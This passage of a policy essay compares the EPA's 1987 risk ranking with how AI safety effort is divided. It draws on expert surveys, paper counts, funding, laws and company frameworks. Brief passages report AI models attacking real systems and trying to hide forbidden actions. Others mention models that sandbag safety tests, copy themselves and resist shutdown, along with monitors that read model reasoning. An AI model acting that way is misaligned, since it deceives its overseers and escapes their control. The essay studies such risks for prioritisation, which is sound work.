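Projects also often had no one responsible for acting on the results. Jones found that the second phase, when participants were supposed to compare the cost and feasibility of solutions, was less rigorous than the ranking, and that most projects never finished setting priorities. In Vermont, that phase had passed to a new governor, while Washington State's governor backed both the project and a bill. These differences help explain why some projects led to action and others did not, but even strong backing in Washington State did not move money between programs.

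States and EPA managers also had little incentive to act on the rankings. The grant conditions that Gutenson lists required states to develop strategies for reducing risks, but not to carry them out or change a budget. EPA managers had little reason to reduce risks outside their own programs. GAO found that 141 of the 146 measures in the agency's management system for 1988 tracked activities, such as permits and inspections, rather than the condition of the environment.

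In Puget Sound, for example, the EPA's program seemed successful because officials had issued every water pollution permit. When the agency examined the water, it found tumors in fish, contaminated sediment almost everywhere, and shellfish beds closing at an increasing rate. A manager who gave up money so that another program could reduce a larger risk would have had fewer permits and inspections to report and would have received no credit for the harm prevented.

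## Does AI safety effort match what experts rank as the largest risks?

People working on artificial intelligence (AI) safety face a choice much like the EPA's. The hazards range from biased hiring software to AI-designed weapons, and time spent researching one is not available for another. Companies, universities, charities and legislatures each decide what to work on, so no single agency makes the choice. Whether they divide their effort sensibly is a separate question from whether they do enough overall.

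In 1987 the EPA's staff could compare expert rankings, effort and public concern for a single list of problems. A similar comparison for AI is still in preparation. According to Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is building an index that will compare experts' recommendations with what developers, businesses and governments do. For now, data on expert rankings, effort and public concern have to come from separate studies, most of which divided up the hazards differently.

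### An expert ranking of 24 risks

The most detailed ranking uses the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The database sorts most of these risks into 24 types. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to rate these types. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

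The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm it might cause within five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. They first did this assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, which makes the result close to an estimate of residual risk. They then repeated it assuming that both would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

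These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | What it covers | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI able to deceive, hack, design weapons or copy itself, whether people misuse it or it goes wrong | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | Companies or countries racing to release AI before it is safe | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
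| Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI to make weapons or malware | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralization | A few groups gaining most of the power and wealth from AI | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | AI unintentionally giving people wrong or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The risks ranked first and fifth differ by only 0.05 of a point, so the order within the top five means little. The panel also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, so an official could safely ignore few of them.

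Average severity is an odd way to rank risks. It treats the five levels as evenly spaced, but the study defined substantial harm (3) as up to 99 casualties and catastrophic harm (5) as more than a million deaths. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm gets the same average as one with an even chance of being negligible (1) or catastrophic, although the second risk's expected death toll is at least 5,000 times higher.

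If the risks were ranked by the chance of catastrophe, false information would drop out of the top five. The panel put that chance at about 17 percent for misalignment (AI that acts against human goals or values) and about 14 percent for governance failure, both higher than its figure for false information.

The list's categories also overlap and mix causes with harms, a fault the Science Advisory Board found in the EPA's 31 problem areas. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, told Burnham that competitive dynamics is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

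Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert to pick three of the 24 risks as their top concerns. An even spread would have put each risk on 12.5 percent of the lists. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was on only 26.8 percent, followed by power centralization (23.5 percent) and deliberate disinformation (22.1 percent). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but 20th by severity.

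Experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, especially for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization, which have no historical record. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures than the panel's, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030, though for a far worse catastrophe. The panel's percentages may well be too high. Overestimating every risk equally would not change the ranking, but a different group rated each one. Only 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 for AI's lack of transparency. If specialists tend to exaggerate the risks they study, some groups may have done so more than others.

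### Who the experts were

Panelists needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The organizers invited people they had identified, asked participants to suggest colleagues, and let others nominate themselves. Of the 826 people they invited through channels they could track, 163 completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose to answer may worry more about AI than other experts do.

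Of the 227 panelists who gave a type of employer, 102 worked at universities and 54 at other research organizations. Twelve worked for governments and nine for frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. The EPA's experts had ranked problems that their own programs dealt with. By contrast, few of the AI experts worked for the developers, governments and regulators to whom they assigned most of the responsibility for reducing the risks.

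This independence is limited. The panel included staff of nonprofits that exist to reduce AI risk, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and those nonprofits have a reason to think the danger is large. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. Two of the bank's employees are among the 188 authors, most of whom were panelists. According to the study, the bank did not influence the data or analysis.

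### What researchers and companies work on

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. It classed 2,182 as AI safety, defined narrowly as work on misaligned, misused or catastrophically dangerous systems. It classed another 4,226 as AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Safety papers grew from 0.5 percent of all papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers.

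Three subjects made up 72 percent of the safety papers:

- interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model (761 papers)
- red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (422)
- alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its designers intend (398)

Hardly any papers covered the subjects closest to the risks that experts ranked as most serious. Silva counted 14 papers on scheming and deception, 11 on testing for dangerous capabilities, two on controlling models that might be untrustworthy, and one on biological risk. Together, these subjects had 28 papers in six years, compared with 1,778 on fairness and discrimination.

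The contrast is real, but the counts exaggerate it. Silva gave each paper one main subject, and the largest safety subjects are methods that apply to several hazards. A paper on tricking a model into explaining how to make a nerve agent could count as red-teaming, and interpretability might one day expose a model that deceives its users. The ten conferences also leave out most of what companies and government institutes publish themselves. When Silva had a second language model repeat part of the sorting, the two models agreed on whether safety or ethics was a central aim for only 85 percent of papers, so a count of one or two papers is unreliable.

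Companies' own documents give nearly the opposite impression. Silva notes that frontier developers' frameworks for deciding when to restrict a model mostly cover the same few dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. Most have no trigger for discrimination, though those of the chipmaker NVIDIA and the model developer Cohere do. However, these frameworks are promises and do not show how many people or how much computing power a company assigns to each danger.

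Silva concludes that the safety field treats harm to some people as catastrophe and harm to Black people as mere bias. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract, and only eight mentioned race. These counts are good evidence that safety researchers leave racial harm to others, but weaker evidence that AI researchers as a whole neglect discrimination, since fairness had more than twice as many papers as any safety subject. Still, only 254 papers in either field focused on race.

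The division between AI safety and AI ethics research also affects how much attention other hazards appear to get. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that AI's effects on workers and the environment feature much more in ethics papers than in safety papers, while only the safety papers used the vocabulary of catastrophe. Anyone who counts only work labeled "safety" will therefore find almost no attention to unemployment and environmental harm. Including ethics papers only partly corrects this, because Silva found just 33 on environmental and societal impact and 58 on labor, a category that includes the work of preparing data for AI.

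For false information, the result depends on what researchers count. Silva found 187 ethics papers on misinformation and public discourse. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched papers from major AI conferences for keywords and found that "information hazards" were one of the two leading safety topics. Their category included factuality, or whether a model's answers are true, which Silva's definitions mostly place outside both safety and ethics. The Delphi study's category was also about unintended errors, so *Brainrot*'s higher count is the better match.

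Chalkidis and Søgaard mainly looked for work on two hazards they consider overlooked: people losing skills because they let AI think for them, and people becoming addicted to it. Of the about 18,000 papers at these conferences in 2025, ten dealt with any threat to cognition or mental health. Seven leading model developers in the United States and China also rarely mentioned such threats in their documents, although they had covered discrimination from the start. This low effort fits the Delphi severity ranking, where overreliance came 20th, but fits less well with the experts' list of top concerns.

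*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted corporate and academic papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability accounted for 255 of the 1,272 corporate papers (20 percent) and 438 of the 3,140 academic papers (14 percent). The corporate papers concentrated on alignment and model testing. Few dealt with what happens after a model is released, when people begin to rely on it, misuse it or lose work to it.

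### Where the money goes

No funder publishes a breakdown of AI safety spending by hazard. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main charitable funders, which together gave about $566 million in 2025, though this total includes some money counted twice. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounted for $409 million of it, so its view of the risks has a large effect on the total.

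The funders' stated aims mostly concern catastrophe. Coefficient Giving's program for founding new organizations automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. The OpenAI Foundation, which expects to give $250 million in 2026, lists biological and cyber defenses, model safety, and AI's effects on young people. It is developing a separate program on the economy. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, supports work on AI misuse, cooperation between AI systems, and the welfare of AI systems.

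These aims resemble the top of the expert ranking, apart from power centralization and false information. But the same funders helped create the field, so the resemblance is not independent confirmation. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, one author's database of events and grants from 2005 to June 2026, records about $764 million in itemized grants from charities and governments. The largest share, $326 million, went to building the field, for example through fellowships and new organizations. Donors worried about catastrophe paid to train people to study it, and some of those people now count as experts.

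Grants also fund only part of the effort. The same database records about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, the subject with the most safety papers in Silva's count. Companies and universities probably pay for most of that research themselves. Driesen's objection to comparing the EPA's budgets for Superfund and clean air applies here too, because a small grant total may only mean that someone else is paying.

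### Which hazards the laws cover

Laws are the one kind of effort that researchers have measured against the same 24 risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* uses a language model to rate more than 1,000 laws, standards and policy documents, as they stood in March 2026. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the most documents covered these five risks:

- security weaknesses in AI systems
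- governance failure
- AI that is incapable or unreliable
- loss of privacy
- lack of transparency

The fewest covered AI welfare, interactions among multiple AI systems, the devaluation of human work and culture, power centralization, and environmental harm.

None of the experts' five most severe risks is among the five that the documents cover most, and power centralization is among the five they cover least. But the map has serious limits. Most of its documents are American, and many are proposals that never became law. An earlier version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned that the language model did not interpret "governance failure" well enough for that result to be usable.

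A count of documents also shows little about how binding they are. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* scored 21 policies and other instruments from 0 to 3 on how far each required action on each of 29 risks. The average score was 0.64. In nearly nine in ten pairings of a policy with a broad type of risk, the policy either didn't mention the risk or used non-binding wording. These are one author's scores, but they suggest that even a risk covered by many documents may be subject to few enforceable rules.

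The map can also make a risk look more neglected than it is, because its source database includes only documents that deal directly with AI. Competition law limits the power of large companies whether or not they make AI, and environmental law applies to data centers as it does to other buildings. The EPA's low effort on workers' exposure to chemicals had a similar explanation.

### What the public fears

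Public concern is the weakest column because few polls cover the same hazards as the expert studies. But *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports both groups' answers to the same questions. In the second half of 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts identified from AI conference programs. This table shows the share of each group who were "extremely" or "very" concerned about three hazards.

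| Hazard | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| AI leading to job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |

The two groups nearly agreed about false information and bias but differed widely on jobs. As in Roper's polls on the environment, people did not have to choose among the hazards, and more than half of the public was highly concerned about all three.

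Whether experts disagree with the public about jobs also depends on which experts are asked, so someone could cite experts to show that the public is right or wrong. Pew surveyed people who had presented or written papers at AI conferences, and three-quarters of them were not highly concerned. The Delphi panel's specialists in inequality and unemployment gave that risk an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe even with pragmatic mitigations. The questions differed, though, and a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe.

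### Comparing the columns

The next table combines the evidence for nine hazards. "Middle" means a hazard was among neither the five most covered nor the five least covered in the MIT map. The table has no column for money because no reliable figures exist for any hazard.

| Hazard | Expert severity ranking | Research papers | Company documents | AI laws and policies | Public highly concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
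| Dangerous capabilities | 1 (tie) | Very few directly on it | Central to frameworks | Middle | No good data |
| Competitive dynamics | 1 (tie) | No good data | No good data | Middle | No good data |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 1 (tie) | Very few on biological risk; no good data on the rest | Central to frameworks | Middle | No good data |
| Power centralization | 4 | No good data | No good data | Among the least covered | No good data |
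| False information | 5 | Many | Frequent mention | Middle | 66% |
| Discrimination | Below 5 | 1,778 | Frequent mention, few triggers | Middle | 55% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Below 5 | Few | No good data | Middle | 56% |
| Environmental harm | Below 5 | Few | No good data | Among the least covered | No good data |
| Overreliance | 20 | Very few | Rare mention | Middle | No good data |

Effort does not consistently follow the expert ranking. Charitable funders and company frameworks concentrate on weapons and dangerous capabilities, as the ranking would suggest, but conference papers and laws mostly do not. Effort does not consistently follow public concern either. False information and discrimination worry most Americans and get a lot of research, but job losses worry just as many and get little. These three hazards are too few to establish a pattern.

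Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five other influences: regulation, companies' financial interests, how easily people can identify a harm, researchers' preference for problems that allow quick progress, and industry's hold over academic research. They say the list rests largely on their own perception, but some of it can be checked against the counts.

Commercial interest fits part of the evidence well. A chatbot that invents facts or insults its users is a bad product, so companies gain from work on accuracy and offensive content. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* gives the example of training models on people's ratings of their answers. This method began as safety research but turned out to make models more useful, and the number of papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. One remedy for overreliance is persuading people to use chatbots less, and companies have much less to gain from that.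 Profit explains the attention to biological weapons less well, because refusing dangerous requests wins few customers, though it may help a company avoid a scandal or a stricter law.

For research papers, ease of study explains more. Silva found that 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated measurements, such as scores on a standard test, and about 1 percent studied people. Researchers can measure a model's accuracy or its resistance to attack this way, but to find out whether AI is concentrating power or eroding people's skills, they would have to follow companies or users for years. Biological risk may also be hard to study. Researchers could test what a model knows about viruses, but Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that academics often lack the data they would need to study malicious uses.

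Power centralization is the strongest candidate for a neglected high risk. Experts ranked it fourth for severity and second among their top concerns, and gave it an 11 percent chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic mitigations. Few AI laws address it, it is hard to study with automated tests, and the companies best placed to limit it would lose by doing so. The case is weaker because no one has counted the papers on it or the work of competition authorities.

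## Could a ranking exercise discipline AI safety priorities?

A ranking disciplines priorities if people who depart from it have to explain why in public, even if their spending doesn't follow it. After the EPA's 1987 ranking, for example, Richard Morgenstern defended the agency's effort on factory and sewage discharges with a reason that others could check. In AI safety, nobody has to explain why power centralization gets so little attention, because funders, companies and governments have not accepted any ranking as a standard for their choices.

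People ranking AI risks would have to decide, as the EPA's staff did, what to list, which harms to count, whether to rank residual or inherent risk, and who should do the ranking. They would also have to decide who must respond to the result, which many of the state projects never did.

### Choosing the list and the harms

A list of AI hazards can easily mix causes with harms, as the MIT list of 24 risks does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, covers AI that can do AI research partly because this ability could make all the other listed threats develop very quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI-assisted pandemics are expected to kill 400 people a year and AI-assisted cyberattacks 100, and that automated research accounts for half of each toll. An assessor who lists all three as separate hazards will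 give them 400, 100 and 250 deaths, a total of 750 instead of 500, because the 250 deaths from automated research are counted twice.

The assessor could avoid this by ranking only the outcomes and then recording how much each cause adds to them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly proposes mapping, step by step, how today's systems could cause a catastrophe, because people mostly discuss extinction risk in vague terms. Such maps would take much longer to make than a list of categories, and many of the steps would be guesses for events that have never happened.

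The next choice is which harms to count, and existing definitions differ more than they seem to. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers which technical work would do most to prevent "severe harm" from AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the same term to decide which model abilities the company should watch most closely. Saeri and colleagues asked their expert panel about "catastrophic" harm. Each definition can be met by either deaths or financial loss, so dividing its financial threshold by its death threshold gives an implied price for a life.

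| Source | Deaths | Financial loss | Loss treated as equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | More than 100 | More than $10 billion | $100 million |
| OpenAI | Thousands (or grave injuries) | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $100 million |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |

These groups' definitions imply prices for a life that differ a thousandfold, though none of the groups set out to price one. Assessors who used the Delphi study's definition would rank mass unemployment, which does mostly economic damage, much higher relative to a lethal hazard than assessors who used either of the other two. The Delphi study's definition also covers damage that is neither physical nor financial, such as discrimination or the loss of privacy, while the first two leave it out.

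Whether to rank inherent or residual risk is a practical question for AI, because a company can test the same model with its safeguards on or off. OpenAI first measures what a model can do, which bears on inherent risk, and then judges whether severe harm could still happen with the safeguards in place, which is residual risk. A ranking of residual risk alone could hide how much that risk depends on keeping the safeguards working.

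One company's safeguards cover only its own models. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run the model. Users can remove safeguards more easily from these models, and the developer cannot recall them after release. A ranking of residual risk for society would have to include them, even if every company that sells access to its models had excellent filters.

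### A common account of the evidence

The closest thing AI has to the Carnegie Mellon team's summary sheets is a review by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel. It covers eight risks in three groups:

- **Malicious use:** AI-generated content for crime, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons
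- **Malfunctions:** unreliable systems and loss of control over AI
- **Systemic risks:** effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices

For each of the eight risks, the writers described what researchers know and where evidence is missing, but they did not rank the risks or recommend policies. They wanted to help governments with what they call the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, and one that waits for firm evidence may leave people exposed. The EPA's advisers had the same difficulty with climate change and proposed treating early action as insurance.

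Shared evidence would narrow the disagreements in a ranking but not remove them. Bengio and colleagues report that the evidence on harm from AI-generated media is robust, while the evidence on some future risks comes from theory, modeling and laboratory studies. Rankers would still have to decide whether to move a hazard up because the evidence on it is weak, as the EPA's cancer group did with consumer products, or to leave it off the main list for that reason, as the Science Advisory Board's health subcommittee did.

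The choice of topics would also affect the ranking. The 2026 edition concentrated on risks that arise from the most advanced AI and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. Power centralization, fourth in the Delphi ranking, has no section of its own. Bengio and colleagues had a good reason to narrow the scope, since a United Nations panel is looking at the broader effects. But a ranking limited to the report's eight risks would leave out several serious candidates.

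### Ranking research instead of hazards

Some groups have gone straight to ranking actions. O'Brien and colleagues divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 experts rated the areas they knew about on two five-point scales, according to how strongly they agreed with these statements:

- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI.
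- **Tractability:** another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a measure they called "promise", with a maximum of 25. The table gives six of the areas, with the number of people who rated each one in parentheses.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
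| Testing whether models can help make weapons of mass destruction | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Understanding the mechanisms of models' reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

The first three areas were among the top four overall. Controlling access scored slightly higher than weapons testing for importance but far lower for promise, because the experts doubted that $10 million would achieve much. A funder with $100 million might reasonably reverse the order of the two.

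The top of the list depends on very few people's ratings. If one of the three people who gave forecasting a 5 for importance had given it a 3, its promise score would have dropped to 18.4 and its rank from first to sixth. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas with too few ratings and cautioned that the results were only directional. Two of the 15 areas they named as most promising scored below their own cut-off of 4 for tractability.

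The scores also don't measure how much each dollar spent would reduce risk. Respondents who strongly agree that something would "significantly" reduce risk could have in mind a cut of 5 percent or 50 percent. Six of the top ten areas involve better tests for dangerous abilities, and a test reduces harm only if someone acts on the result.

Asking researchers whether their own specialties deserved more money also created a conflict of interest. All but one of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues took this as a strong signal to funders, but it is also what one would expect from people rating their own fields. Only one respondent gave government as a main employer. A panel with more people from outside the research would reduce this conflict, though it would need help judging what is tractable.

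*Introducing AI Security Priorities*, by the AI security company Irregular, gives separate top-ten lists for importance and cost-effectiveness. This makes the trade-off between the two visible, whereas multiplying the scores hides it. The most cost-effective projects include common protocols for assessing systems and responding to incidents, while the most important tend to need governments, large partnerships or deep technical research. Many other agendas do not rank their topics. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), for example, covers a wide range of research topics but, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, does not put them in order.

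### Companies' thresholds as a ranking

Companies that build frontier models already rank hazards when they decide which ones can delay a release. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI put three abilities in the top group, its "tracked categories": helping with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It tests for these whenever it releases a model the framework covers, and it has to have safeguards ready before a model that reaches a set threshold goes out. To join the group, a risk must meet five criteria:

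- there is a plausible way for the ability to cause severe harm
- OpenAI can measure the ability
- the harm would be severe
- the harm was not already possible, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021
- the harm would be immediate, or impossible to put right

A second group, the "research categories", gets further study but has no thresholds of its own. It includes nuclear and radiological weapons, models that deliberately do badly on safety tests, and models that can copy themselves and resist shutdown.

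The criteria are more explicit than anything the EPA had before 1987, and outsiders can argue with them. The measurement criterion is the most questionable because, as a guide to priorities, it favors hazards that researchers already understand. Power centralization, for example, would have trouble qualifying. The criterion does make sense for a threshold, since a company cannot enforce a limit it cannot test.

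OpenAI has also moved persuasion off the list of hazards. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would instead handle it through rules on how its models behave, limits on their use in political campaigns, and investigations of misuse. Because there was a list, people could see the change and ask whether the other measures were adequate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated the company's promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy had committed the company to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place. Anthropic made a more basic change in February 2026, when it separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to following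 the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic's change of course broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Whether or not he was right, the written commitment imposed some discipline, because it made the departure obvious and Anthropic had to defend it. But it did not stop the company from making the change.

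The newer policy relies more on public disclosure. Anthropic sets public safety goals, grades its own progress, and publishes reports on whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. A company that writes and grades its own goals can choose easy ones. Outside review partly addresses this problem. In April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, gained the power to request an outside review, according to the policy's change log.

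The hazards that companies choose to list in their frameworks can also influence legislation. GovAI, a research center on AI governance, notes that such frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. If companies leave out a hazard for their own convenience, the law may omit it too.

### When the order depends on the estimator

The hardest comparison is between a hazard that does steady harm and one that may never happen. Suppose hazard A kills 1,000 people every year. Hazard B would kill 10 million people if it happened, and experts' estimates of the annual chance range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. The expected toll from B is then between 100 deaths a year (10,000,000 ÷ 100,000) and 100,000 (10,000,000 ÷ 100). Depending on which expert's estimate the assessor uses, B could be anywhere from a tenth as bad as A to 100 times as bad.

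Asking more experts may not help, because someone has to combine their answers. Suppose two experts put a risk at 1 in 100,000 and a third puts it at 1 in 100. Three common ways of combining these estimates give three different rankings.

| Method | Combined chance per year | Expected deaths per year | Position of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle estimate) | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | Below A |
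| Geometric mean (the cube root of the three multiplied together) | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | Tied with A |
| Ordinary average | About 1 in 300 | About 33,400 | Above A |

The ordinary average depends mostly on the most worried expert's estimate, while the median ignores how high that estimate is, though neither is wrong. The spread is plausible, since forecasting tournaments and the Delphi panel differed by a factor of 30 or more on the chance of an AI catastrophe, although they defined it differently.

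Waiting for experience would do little to settle how likely an AI disaster is. If the chance is 1 in 100 a year, there is about a 60 percent chance of going 50 years without one, and if it is 1 in 100,000, 50 years without one is almost certain. Fifty such years would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure, and people would have to set priorities in the meantime.

An assessor can still narrow the disagreement. By expected deaths, B outranks A only if its annual chance is above 1 in 10,000, the point at which both have an expected toll of 1,000 a year. The experts then only have to say whether they think the chance is above or below that threshold, and what evidence would change their minds. Someone who ranks B first despite believing the chance is lower must have another reason, such as the view that 10 million deaths at once are worse than the same number spread over centuries.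 That is a legitimate value judgment, and other people can recognize it as one.

### What one experiment can change

Evidence about a catastrophe usually has to come from the steps that would lead to it. One step toward an AI-assisted biological attack is AI helping untrained people do skilled laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The study randomly assigned 77 to have access to the leading chatbots of the time as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone.

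For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that resemble parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The judges did not know who had used AI. The chatbots' safety filters were off, so the trial is better evidence about inherent risk than about residual risk.

Only four of the AI users (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of those without AI (6.6 percent). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without, or 150 extra successes for every 1,000 novices using AI. AI users had no extra successes in the trial, but with so few successes in either group, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

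Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on the core sequence by about 1.3, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 in 1,000 succeed without AI, about 21 more would succeed with it, or 89 more at the top of the range. An assessor who had relied on the forecasts would have good reason to lower their estimate of the danger AI adds, and the hazard could then rank below one it had narrowly outranked.

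The forecasters were wrong mainly about how hard the work is. They expected AI to multiply success by 2.25, which is still within the plausible range. The trial was also too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. AI users got further than the others on 21 of the 22 tracked steps, so a longer trial might have found a larger benefit. Later models are much more capable than those of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues advised against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

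A different measurement would have moved the hazard up the ranking. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The laboratory trial is better evidence about hands-on skill, but the computer tests may be better evidence about planning, so an assessor who had seen only one of them could badly misjudge the hazard.

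New evidence can also arrive very quickly. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after tests over the previous few days, the company could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in its upcoming Astra model. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

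OpenAI presumed that a model might be dangerous and looked for evidence that it was not. Someone who presumed the opposite could read the biology trial as a reason to worry less. A ranking needs one rule for both cases, or hazards will change rank merely because different people assessed them.

### Working on what looks solvable

Even with a settled ranking, a research team would have to ask where it could make progress. Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly been trying to fully understand the mechanisms inside neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explained in December that the team now favors work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

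Part of the reason was need. Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's models, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor models by reading that reasoning may miss more. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic wanted to know why. Tractability also mattered. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but methods that translate a model's internal activity into text were already useful enough for Anthropic to build monitors on them, though Lindsey did not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

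Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team was choosing problems by its comparative advantage and by whether it could measure progress.

In the 2025 expert survey, the two closest areas of research tied overall at 17.5. Understanding the mechanisms of models' reasoning scored higher for importance, and applying interpretability methods scored higher for tractability. A team that wants results within 18 months has good reason to choose the second. But if every team uses that time limit, nobody will do the slower work, which the raters considered more important.

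Lindsey gave reasons for the change, as discipline requires, and readers can judge them. But readers can't see which hazards the team passed over, because there was no ranking to compare the choice with. If there had been, the team could have written that a certain hazard ranked higher but that it saw no way to make progress on it. Another team or a more patient funder might then have worked on that hazard.

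### Keeping a ranking up to date

A ranking of AI hazards would go out of date much faster than the EPA's did. Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence published before December 2025 and concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for a serious loss of control. Within a year, developers were investigating real attacks by their own models. The attacks fell far short of the scenario in the review, in which nobody has a clear way to regain control, but they are evidence about how likely that scenario is.

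Surveys of opinion go out of date just as quickly. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes a survey of national security specialists. Many of them had revised their predictions in the previous few months, and several cybersecurity incidents involving loss of control of frontier models happened after the survey closed.

Repeating a large survey every few months would exhaust the experts. It would take less work to write down, for each close pair of hazards, the result that would reverse their order, and to review a pair only when its result appears. In the example above, that would be any evidence that put the chance of B clearly on one side of 1 in 10,000. This works for hazards that someone is measuring, but the others would keep their old ranks however much they had changed.

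When no one publishes a ranking because it would be uncertain, priorities usually still rest on an unstated one. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, complain that current methods often rely on selective tests and undocumented assumptions about which risks matter most. O'Brien and colleagues worry that, without explicit guidance, money will go to the most visible laboratories and already fashionable approaches. Publishing a ranking at least lets others correct its errors. But people may treat rough scores as precise, as some readers did with the EPA's lists, and forget risks that were left off for lack of data.

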